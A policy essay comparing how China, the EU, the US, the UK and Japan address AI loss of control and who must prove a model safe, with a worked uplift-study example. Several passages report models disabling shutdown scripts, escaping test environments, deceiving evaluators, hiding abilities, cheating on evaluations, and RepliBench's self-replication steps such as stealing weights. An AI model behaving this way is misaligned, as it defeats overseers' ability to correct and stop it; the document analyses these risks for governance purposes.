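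A system can be out of control in one of these senses but not the other. An agent that opens files it shouldn't, but stops as soon as an engineer tells it to, is out of control only in the first sense. Scheduling software that follows all its rules is out of control only in the second sense if a hospital has come to depend on it so much that nobody can switch it off without endangering patients.

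The Code's definition, which concerns "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", is close to the second sense. The American definition of a control incident is closer to the first, because it covers agents that go beyond their task even if the operator can stop them at any time. Neither definition requires a catastrophe, so an official who takes "loss of control" to mean human extinction will misunderstand both.

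### How China's warnings changed from 2024 to 2026

TC260, China's standards committee, included loss of control in its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, released on 9 September 2024. It put this risk last in the list, under ethics. TC260 wrote that AI might acquire outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. It cited no tests or trends to support this, apart from the fast development of AI in general.

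The translation affects how confident the warning sounds. TC260's English version reads "there is a risk" of these things. According to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, the document said they could not be ruled out. This second wording is weaker and claims little more than that the harms are conceivable.

TC260 dealt with weapons much more concretely in the same document. It warned that AI could make it far easier for non-experts to design and make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It said developers should keep sensitive material on these weapons out of training data and trace how customers used their systems. By contrast, its measures against ethical risks began with filtering training data and checking outputs, which would do more to reduce prejudice than to control an AI that seeks power.

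Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes a warning that "it cannot be excluded" that AI will make sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence and then compete with humanity for control. The evidence was no better than a year earlier, but this time the warning led TC260 to add a governance principle of trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, a year before version 3.0.

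The measures became more specific too. Sheehan and Singer note that an appendix on trustworthy AI put human control first and called for people to make the final decision at critical stages. For "extreme situations", TC260 suggested circuit breakers and one-click controls. These would help with ordinary misbehavior by an agent, but might not help with the suddenly superintelligent system in the warning, which could presumably anticipate a stop button.

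The largest change in the evidence came with version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. TC260 added an entry on models that behave unexpectedly and classed this as a technical fault of models rather than a remote effect on society. The entry covers models that take permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It presents the cases of disabled shutdown scripts and escapes from test environments as events that have already happened. A separate passage on cyberattacks mentions research and tests in which advanced models repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks on their own.

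TC260 attributes the shutdown and escape cases only to "industry reports", without naming the models or the tests. By the standards of the AISI paper that compared research on scheming with research on apes, this would be weak evidence, because a reader can't check whether the instructions had encouraged the behaviour. Even so, a report that a model disabled a shutdown script describes an event, so somebody can confirm or refute it, which nobody could do with the 2024 warning.

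In the preface's passage on self-improving AI, TC260 extrapolates from early signs but makes no predictions. It only recommends attention and vigilance in case progress outruns human control. The framework still lists the possibility that AI escapes human control altogether as a separate, "derivative" risk.

Principle 1.5, on preventing loss of control, now lists runaway agents as a prominent risk. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control. The general principles also include studying common norms for responding to catastrophic risks. In 2024, the list of risks requiring timely measures covered threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Version 3.0 adds threats to human survival and development.

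Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar interviewed in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, attributed the new emphasis to the arrival of AI agents. Wen said regulators used to deal with offline behaviour that moved onto the internet, but an agent's online actions now affect the physical world.

### How seriously China takes the risk

China's top leadership has also raised the issue of losing control of AI. AsiaOne reports that Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". Two months earlier, the cyberspace regulator and other agencies had issued guidelines on agents that list "operational loss of control" as a risk alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities. Under the guidelines, developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines use "loss of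 control" in its everyday sense, not to mean an AI that seeks power.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar statements by Chinese officials, including a call to ensure that "mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI is an American research institute that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it had a reason to look for encouraging quotations.

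Other sources suggest that China gives loss of control over AI a lower priority. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a report by a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that control over political content had been the main driver of China's binding AI rules and would probably remain so. The pass marks for chatbots support their view, because a provider can meet every one without testing whether its model resists shutdown.

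### Loss of control in the US, the UK and Japan

The US government wrote about loss of control earlier than China did. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined a class of potentially dangerous models and gave three examples of dangerous capabilities, one of which was "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, Biden told the testing centre to examine whether models could carry out malicious acts autonomously or automate the development of other dangerous models. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the centre's mandate of June 2025 lists only the three misuse examples.

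Loss of control remained a subject of US federal policy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work inside. A post on CAISI's research blog describes agents that cheat on evaluations, a minor form of loss of control. In October 2026, three agencies defined control incidents after AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. Federal officials thus returned to the subject once they had cases to point to, which fits an emphasis on demonstrable risks.

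American legislators went further than the agencies, so CAISI's mandate alone does not fully describe the American position. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control appears in California's Senate Bill 53 and in a federal bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The Californian law applies to the largest developers, many of which are headquartered in the state.

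The UK government's founding paper for AISI, published in November 2023, listed loss of control among the subjects of the institute's evaluations because people might no longer be able to constrain increasingly capable and autonomous systems. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

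Loss of control wasn't among those examples, but AISI researchers continued to study it. In April 2025, they published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that cover the steps a model would need to copy itself without permission. It would have to obtain money and computing power, steal its own weights, install itself elsewhere and stay there. The best model they tested scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when allowed ten attempts at each task. Models have become far more capable since then, but the researchers concluded at the time that no model they had tested was a credible threat, because a model can succeed at many of the steps without being able to complete all of them.

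In July 2025 AISI also launched a fund for research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The institute got some unplanned evidence in August 2026, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the restrictions of an AISI test environment, according to AsiaOne. The British case shows how easy it is to read too much into a change of name or a short list of examples.

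Japan took up future harms mainly through diplomacy. As chair of the G7 in 2023, it led work on a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI, which covers the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. Its domestic work emphasised nearer problems. None of the ten headings in the Japan AI Safety Institute's 2024 guide is about loss of control, though an evaluator could raise it under unintended use or robustness.

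Japan's AI Basic Plan of December 2025 combines promoting innovation with responding to risks, and commits the government to an "agile" approach that changes as the technology does. For unforeseen risks, officials plan mainly to notice new harms and revise policy quickly, rather than try to predict every harm. The Cabinet did adopt a second plan about seven months later. This approach works if new harms start small, but would be too slow for a sudden, large-scale one. The working group that met in October 2026 began to address this gap, because its remit included powerful AI that endangers lives by behaving unexpectedly.

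The last column of this table is a judgement about the kind of evidence that each text relies on.

| Date | Government | Document or event | Treatment of loss of control | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US | Executive Order 14110, revoked January 2025 | Evasion of human control as a dangerous capability | Capability, mostly unmeasured |
| November 2023 | UK | Founding paper of AISI | A subject for evaluation | Extrapolation |
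| June 2024 | EU | AI Act, recital 110 | Problems of control and self-replication among possible systemic risks | Mixed |
| September 2024 | China | Framework 1.0 | A future ethical risk | Only conceivable |
| February 2025 | UK | Renaming of AISI | Not among the ministers' examples; research continues | Measured steps |
| June 2025 | US | Mandate of the testing centre | Not among the examples | None given |
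| July 2025 | EU | Code of Practice | One of four risks that signatories must assess | Measured capabilities and extrapolation |
| September 2025 | China | Framework 2.0 | A governance principle; sudden leaps in intelligence | Only conceivable |
| September 2026 | China | Framework 3.0 | A present fault of models and a future risk | Reported cases and extrapolation |
| October 2026 | US | Key practices on incidents | A type of incident to detect and handle | Observed events |
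| October 2026 | Japan | Cabinet Office working group | Unexpected behaviour that endangers lives | Left open |

### A precautionary EU and an empirical US?

People often say that the EU acts on what might go wrong with a technology, while the US waits for proof. This is partly true of AI. Signatories of the Code must assess loss of control and forecast when their models will reach new levels of risk, while CAISI has no such instruction. Under the American order on gold standard science, agency staff are also asked to justify very cautious assumptions, whereas the Code explicitly endorses precaution where data are lacking.

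But the EU and US texts on testing differ less than the slogan suggests. The Code sets measurable tiers for even its most speculative named risk, and EU judges have ruled out precaution based on pure conjecture. In the US, CAISI can test whether a model can help with chemical weapons without waiting for an attack. For a biological or cyber risk, officials in both places would want much the same evidence, namely a good test of what the model can do. They differ most over harms that depend on the model's own tendencies or on future models.

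The American mandate is more precautionary about foreign systems. CAISI is to assess "potential security vulnerabilities" in adversaries' systems, "including the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A possibility is enough to start an investigation, and this part of the mandate doesn't use the word "demonstrable". This is sensible because a competent spy would hide a backdoor well. But any model that hides its abilities from evaluators, foreign or American, presents the same difficulty.

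China reverses this asymmetry. Its state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, AsiaOne reports. China's approach also can't be placed on a scale from precautionary to empirical, because TC260 has warned of more remote harms than either the Commission or CAISI, including self-aware AI, but in frameworks that no developer has to follow.

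## Who has to prove that a model is safe or dangerous

Governments that worry about the same harm can still disagree about what should happen when a test for it is inconclusive. Suppose a developer runs an uplift study in which 80 novices attempt one step of a virology procedure. Twelve of the 40 who can use a new model succeed (30%), against six of the 40 who can't (15%). The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 33. The model may make no difference, or it may triple a novice's chance of success, so the study doesn't establish whether the model is safe or dangerous.

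### Producing the evidence and losing without it

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Lawyers distinguish it from the duty to produce evidence, which can fall on someone else. When a patient sues a hospital for negligence, a court can order the hospital to hand over its records, but the patient still loses if the records are inconclusive. In a driving test, by contrast, the burden falls on the person being judged. The examiner gathers the evidence by watching, and the candidate fails if the examiner isn't convinced.

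AI developers have the models and usage logs and employ most of the people who understand them, so almost any rule that requires evidence will require it from developers. A government can impose that duty and still let developers release a model when the evidence is unclear.

If doubt does count against the developer, someone has to decide how much uplift is tolerable, because no experiment can show that uplift is exactly zero, only that it is probably below some figure. Suppose the limit is 10 percentage points, the model has no effect, and the expected success rate is 15% in both groups. The developer would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance that the whole confidence interval falls below the limit. If the limit were 5 points, it would need about 800 in each group.

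### The EU's presumption and the developer's case for release

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data would just exceed the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

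Article 52 lets the developer rebut the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer might argue, for instance, that an inefficient training run left its model far behind the most advanced ones. The developer has to produce the evidence, and if it is inconclusive or doesn't persuade the Commission, the model keeps its classification.

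For a model below the threshold, the Commission has to show that it poses systemic risk. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria in an annex to the Act such as the model's capabilities and number of users. The Commission says in its published answers on the Act that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but it has to give new reasons.

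The presumption means that the Commission doesn't have to prove that each large model is dangerous, but it also covers some models that aren't. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked for a "rapid and reliable" way to contest the presumption, in a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation.

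Developers must evaluate models with systemic risk, and assess and mitigate the risks. Those who sign the Code also commit to a full assessment before release. If they judge a risk unacceptable, they add safeguards and start the assessment again. They must describe and justify their criteria for acceptable risk in a written framework and confirm that framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

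The Code's recitals say that signatories will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. A developer therefore can't rely on a less advanced test if the result is unclear. But developers write their own acceptance criteria, so they have a lot of influence over how much they have to prove.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties since 2 August 2026. It can request documents under Article 91. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through a programming interface or to the source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

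The Commission can demand safeguards because of a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". So although the developer has to justify releasing the model, the Commission has to justify overruling the developer's judgement. The Act is vaguer about the harshest measure, which is requesting that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may do this "where necessary and appropriate", and Article 93 sets no separate standard of evidence for it.

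On 1 June 2026 the Commission confirmed a deal with Anthropic for access to the company's Mythos model, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. At the time, the Commission could not yet compel access under the Act.

The Commission also proposed amendments to the Act before enforcement began. They included postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems by up to 16 months and giving the AI Office oversight of AI systems built on general-purpose models. None of the changes the Commission listed would shift the burden of proof for models with systemic risk.

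### China before launch

Article 17 of China's Interim Measures requires a safety assessment and a filing for generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The developer produces the evidence, mostly by running the fixed tests in the national standard. The Measures don't specify who bears the burden of proof if the assessment is inconclusive. In practice the developer presumably does, because officials can withhold the filing if they aren't satisfied, and the service can't lawfully launch without it.

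The Measures exempt organisations from this burden if they develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a model that only a company's own engineers use needs no filing.

Chinese regulators enforce the rules. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI, they took action against more than 14,000 products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). It also reports that China's economic planning agency wants to speed up work on a general AI law. Duan (2026), in *China AI Note*, lists the laws that already bind developers, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

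### China after harm

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published an opinion on AI disputes, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*. Its 24 articles set out how judges should apply existing law. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that such an opinion has considerable authority in practice, although it is neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation.

Chinese civil law has three kinds of liability. Under ordinary fault liability, the claimant must prove that the defendant was at fault. Under presumed fault, the defendant must prove that it wasn't. Under no-fault liability, the defendant can be liable even if it did everything properly. Article 3 of the opinion makes ordinary fault liability the rule for AI unless a law provides otherwise, so harm alone is not enough to make a chatbot provider liable.

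Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, its potential risks, what the developer did to prevent harm and what was technically possible. According to Zhao, the court said it chose fault liability because heavier liability could discourage innovation while the industry is young.

Article 7 applies this to chatbots that damage someone's reputation or privacy. If a chatbot falsely calls a teacher a thief, she can notify the provider, giving her identity and initial evidence. The provider must then act promptly, for instance by stopping the false output, or it becomes liable. Zhou Jiahai, head of the court's research office, argued that a provider can't foresee every prompt or review every answer in advance (Cheng 2026, *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线*).

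A provider can't always wait for a complaint, though. In *技术不是“免责牌”*, Jiang Peishan (2026) reports that members of the court's judicial committee insisted that companies shouldn't take the profits without the responsibility. Under the Civil Code, judges may still hold a provider liable if it knew or should have known of an obvious infringement, even if no one has notified it.

Lower courts had already reached different outcomes. In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court found a provider not liable for a chatbot's false statements. The court treated generative AI as a service, so it applied fault liability instead of strict product liability, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*. A court in Nanjing held another provider liable for false information that harmed someone's reputation, as MLex reports in *Nanjing appeal court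 holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026). The decisions are compatible, because under a fault rule liability depends on whether the provider was careful.

Sun Haoliang (2026) points out in *规则转译* that the opinion instead puts physical products such as self-driving cars under product liability, where the main question is whether the product was defective. The liability rule for the same language model could therefore depend on whether it is used in a chatbot or a car.

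The opinion treats the duty to produce evidence separately, most clearly in copyright cases. Suppose a photographer claims that an image generator copied her work. She must first show that the system produced the image and that it is substantially similar to hers. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model works (Liu Yan 2026, *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*), evidence the photographer couldn't get herself.

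If a party holds relevant documents or data and refuses without good reason to hand them over, the court may accept the other side's claim that the material is unfavourable to the holder. Cheng gives the example of a carmaker that holds the data from a crash. This rule makes it risky to hide a bad test, although a claimant has to know or suspect that the test exists.

The courts can also act before all the harm has happened. Someone whose face appears in a sexual deepfake can apply for an injunction if she has evidence that delay would cause damage that would be hard to repair. But this procedure protects personality rights such as reputation and privacy, so it wouldn't help a person who feared an AI-assisted epidemic.

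### Voluntary testing and an export ban in the US

American federal agencies test unreleased models under agreements that developers are free to decline. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 added a process for giving the government up to 30 days of access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that several agencies had 60 days to set it up. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, officials had considered 90 days of access.

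The order has no rule for unclear results because it does not have the government decide whether a model is released. The White House denied conducting any oversight of AI models and called that level of involvement overreach, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

Lawyers were less sure that the process would remain voluntary in practice. Mondaq's article warns that a developer that does not take part could attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests the framework could become the basis for more substantial oversight.

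The government used a much stronger power ten days later. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the requirement, which applied worldwide "until further notice". It also covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic employees. The company disabled both models for everyone that night.

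Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and access to them. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) gives the legal basis as section 744.22(b) of the export rules, which concerns military intelligence users. That section lets officials require a licence if they see an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to such users. It has no numerical threshold and doesn't require officials to publish their evidence.

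Two reasons for the action became public. Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the government was concerned about reported ways of "jailbreaking" the models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government hadn't disclosed the order itself.

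These reasons need different evidence. Testers can try a jailbreak and count how often it works. A risk of foreign military use depends on who might get access and what they would gain, which the government may know only from secret intelligence. The government published no test results for either reason, so outsiders couldn't judge how strong the evidence was.

The department soon eased the controls, letting a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 late in June. Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, citing an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, as Fox Business reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among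 other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

The word "now" suggests that something had changed since 12 June, perhaps the safeguards or only what officials knew about them. Without the evaluation, a competitor can't use the episode to work out what it would have to show to avoid the same treatment.

The decision was subject to little outside review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The export control statute also exempts such decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, so a company has few ways to challenge the evidence in court.

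So in June 2026 the US had two nearly opposite rules. The executive order let developers release a model despite doubts about its safety, but the letter barred Anthropic from offering its models to foreigners until it had satisfied officials, by a standard outsiders couldn't see. The letter applied only to exports, but a company that can't reliably tell foreign users from American ones may have to withdraw a model entirely.

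### California's duty to publish

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose how they assess risk. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would be subject to the EU's presumption but not to the Californian law.

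Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far they involved outside evaluators. The risks covered include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon and so contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

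The state doesn't approve models before release, and the law sets no maximum risk. But if a developer's framework promises to hold back a model after an unclear test result, releasing that model would break the law. This gives careful developers a reason to promise less, though public criticism of weak frameworks is supposed to push them to promise more. According to Merits & Tree, Illinois enacted its own AI safety law in July 2026.

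### Cooperation in the UK and Japan

AISI tests models with the developers' consent. In their statement, the chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter admired the institute's ability to recruit top experts but noted that it has no regulation to enforce. It can produce better evidence than many regulators, but it can't demand a model from an unwilling developer or block a release on the grounds that the evidence is unclear.

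The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation on developers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, reintroduced his own bill to create an AI authority in March 2025, but such bills rarely become law without government support. Ministers could therefore ask for another test, but the AISI arrangement gives them no power to require one.

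In Japan, the AI Promotion Act's duty to cooperate could plausibly include answering questions about a safety test, but a company that refused would face no penalty. The Act does not require anyone to test a model before release, and it has no rule about unclear test results. The bill outlined in November 2026 would add binding duties for developers of the most capable systems.

### One unclear study under five governments

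In the study discussed earlier, 12 of 40 novices succeeded with the model and 6 of 40 without it. Its developer, in this hypothetical case, is a large company that used enough computing power in training to fall under both the EU and the Californian rules, has signed the EU's Code and wants to offer a public chatbot in all five places.

| Place | Who must act next | If the evidence stays unclear | What the texts leave open |
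|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The developer, which must judge the risk against its own criteria and add safeguards if it is unacceptable | The developer may proceed only if it can justify the risk as acceptable | Which part of the interval to compare with a risk tier |
| China | The developer, which must complete the usual assessment and filing | The fixed tests don't depend on the study; after harm, a claimant must normally prove fault | Whether officials could refuse a filing because of the study |
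| US, federal | Nobody, unless the government intervenes | The developer may release the model | What evidence would justify an export licence requirement |
| California | The developer, which must follow and publish its framework | The developer may release the model if its framework allows it | How a framework should treat unclear results |
| UK | Nobody | The developer may release the model | What should follow from an AISI finding |
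| Japan | Nobody, unless the government asks for cooperation | The developer may release the model | Whether such a study would trigger the planned duties |

The EU is the only one of the five where the developer must deal with the doubt about biological risk before release. How hard this is depends on the developer's own risk tiers. Suppose its unacceptable tier began at 20 points of uplift. The measured difference of 15 points falls below that, but the top of the interval, at 33, is well above it. The Code requires a safety margin but doesn't specify its size, so the model would pass if the developer chose a margin of three points and fail if it chose ten.

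A study four times as large, with 160 people in each group, might help. If the success rates stayed the same, the interval would run from about 6 to 24 points. That would establish that the model helps novices, but not whether it helps them by more than 20 points, so the developer might still need to add safeguards after paying for the extra volunteers.

The Commission could also run its own study. Suppose it repeated the experiment with 80 new volunteers and got the same numbers. Neither study alone would establish any uplift, but the combined interval would run from about 2 to 28 points. It is unclear whether this would amount to a "serious and substantiated concern", because the Act doesn't define the phrase in statistical terms. An official could reasonably consider the severity of a biological attack as well as the interval.

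The same study would fit poorly into China's pre-launch process, because the required tests examine a chatbot's answers rather than how much those answers help a novice in a laboratory. A cautious official might still treat the result as a danger to national security, but there is no pass mark for it.

If someone later used the chatbot in an attack, a victim in China who sued would have to prove that the developer was at fault. The study might help her show that the developer knew of a potential risk. The developer could reply that the result was inconclusive and that it had taken reasonable precautions. The Supreme People's Court lists potential risk and preventive measures among the factors for judges to weigh, but doesn't rank them. The victim would also have to connect the attack with the chatbot, which could be difficult if the attacker had used several sources.

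The American order of June 2026 wouldn't cover this case, because officials designate models under it based on their cyber capabilities. The process described in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* wouldn't measure help with virology. The government's testing centre could test the model for biological risk if the developer agreed, but it couldn't block the release.

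The government could still use export controls. A separate section of the rules covers exports that might contribute to chemical or biological weapons, and it too allows the government to require a particular company to get a licence because of an "unacceptable risk". One official might find a possible tripling of novices' success unacceptable, while another might decide that an interval that includes zero shows nothing. The public can't tell from the Anthropic letters which view officials would take, because it never saw the evaluation behind them.

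In California the developer would have to summarise the study without making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Writing that the study "found no uplift" would arguably mislead readers, because the volunteers with the model succeeded twice as often as those without it. A fair summary would include the group sizes and the interval to show readers how inconclusive the result was.

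Japan's planned law might eventually give a clearer answer than its current one. It would cover AI that could assist a biological attack, but it is unclear whether 15 points of uplift with a large margin of error would be enough to show that a model could do so. The drafters could avoid this problem by basing developers' duties on a model's general performance instead of a proven ability to help attackers. That would resemble the EU's presumption, and developers would have to take precautions without anyone first proving that their models were dangerous.

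These rules also affect whether anyone runs the study. A developer with no duty to test can avoid an awkward result by not testing. Fault liability may further discourage testing, since a victim could use an unclear study as evidence that the developer had been warned, but it could also encourage testing, since a court might see failure to test as careless. The EU reduces the problem by requiring evaluations of models with systemic risk, though developers still choose many of the methods and could prefer a benchmark to an expensive trial with human volunteers.

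## How much evidence a government should need before it acts

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophic harm. He said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

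*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these and similar statements in order to argue against them. It criticizes, among others, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors, who wrote in 2024 that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt highly committal policies. Both sides want policy to rest on evidence, but they disagree about how strong the evidence must be before a government restricts a model.

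The argument for a high standard runs roughly as follows:

1. Restrictions on AI are costly.
2. Forecasts of serious harm from AI are unreliable.
3. So governments should restrict AI only when they have credible evidence that it adds risk to what existing technology already poses.

### Restrictions are costly

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan defend the first premise in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They think a measure needs a stronger justification if it targets harms nobody has demonstrated, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A few weeks later, the US Commerce Secretary restricted Anthropic's models by letter. His order arguably met all three conditions, although Congress had granted him the power he used.

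Their main historical example is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Officials at the time could hardly have estimated how much a permanent restriction would have cost.

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions on AI would achieve much. The core techniques for building AI are well known and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, whereas nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They would rather invest in resilience, for instance by helping hospitals find flaws in their software and by screening orders for synthetic DNA, which makes an attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI.

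This shows that the burden a measure imposes matters, but that burden varies enormously between measures. Holding a model back for three weeks of testing is much less of a burden than banning it. A delay of a few months can also be valuable, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. Building resilience instead would take time, because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has a poor record on all three.

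### Forecasts of catastrophe are unreliable

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) defends the second premise for the most extreme harm, human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones. For extinction caused by AI, there are no comparable past events and no reliable theory, so forecasters have to rely on judgement.

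Estimates of AI risk differ widely. In a tournament in late 2022, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with good records of predicting other events, spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Past accuracy is little help in choosing between them. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. A forecaster who puts every one-in-a-million risk at 1% could therefore have an excellent record.

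*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities because they let people check later who was right. People can do this for predictions about next year's models, but not for predictions of extinction. A stronger reply is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is negligible. Nor can Narayanan and Kapoor be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary. They answer that the burden of evidence falls on those who want to limit other people's freedom. This is a view about which side should prevail when the evidence is inconclusive, and it doesn't follow from any claim about forecasting.

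The premise is also weaker for less extreme harms. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones, such as when models will reach a given score on a test. Estimating whether next year's model could break into a hospital's network is more like forecasting a milestone than forecasting extinction, because evaluators can measure how today's models do on similar tasks.

### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the extra risk AI creates beyond what people could already do with existing tools, such as a search engine. If a chatbot repeats instructions that anyone can find in a library, its marginal risk is small, even if the answer looks alarming. Researchers tried to measure marginal risk in the uplift study where 15% of novices succeeded without a model and 30% succeeded with one.

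Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed a framework for analysing the marginal risk of open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps, which might go like this for criminals who clone a relative's voice to ask for money:

1. Specify the threat: who would call whom, and with what software.
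2. Estimate the existing risk, such as how much money telephone fraudsters already take without AI.
3. List the existing defences, such as banks that delay unusual transfers.
4. Present evidence of the added risk, for example how many more people pay when the voice is cloned.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models (the risk they add beyond that of existing technologies) for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't measure models systematically against such baselines.

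Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks. He recalls that many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and says that far stronger models have since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. He adds that deepfakes didn't skew the 2024 US presidential election as people had feared.

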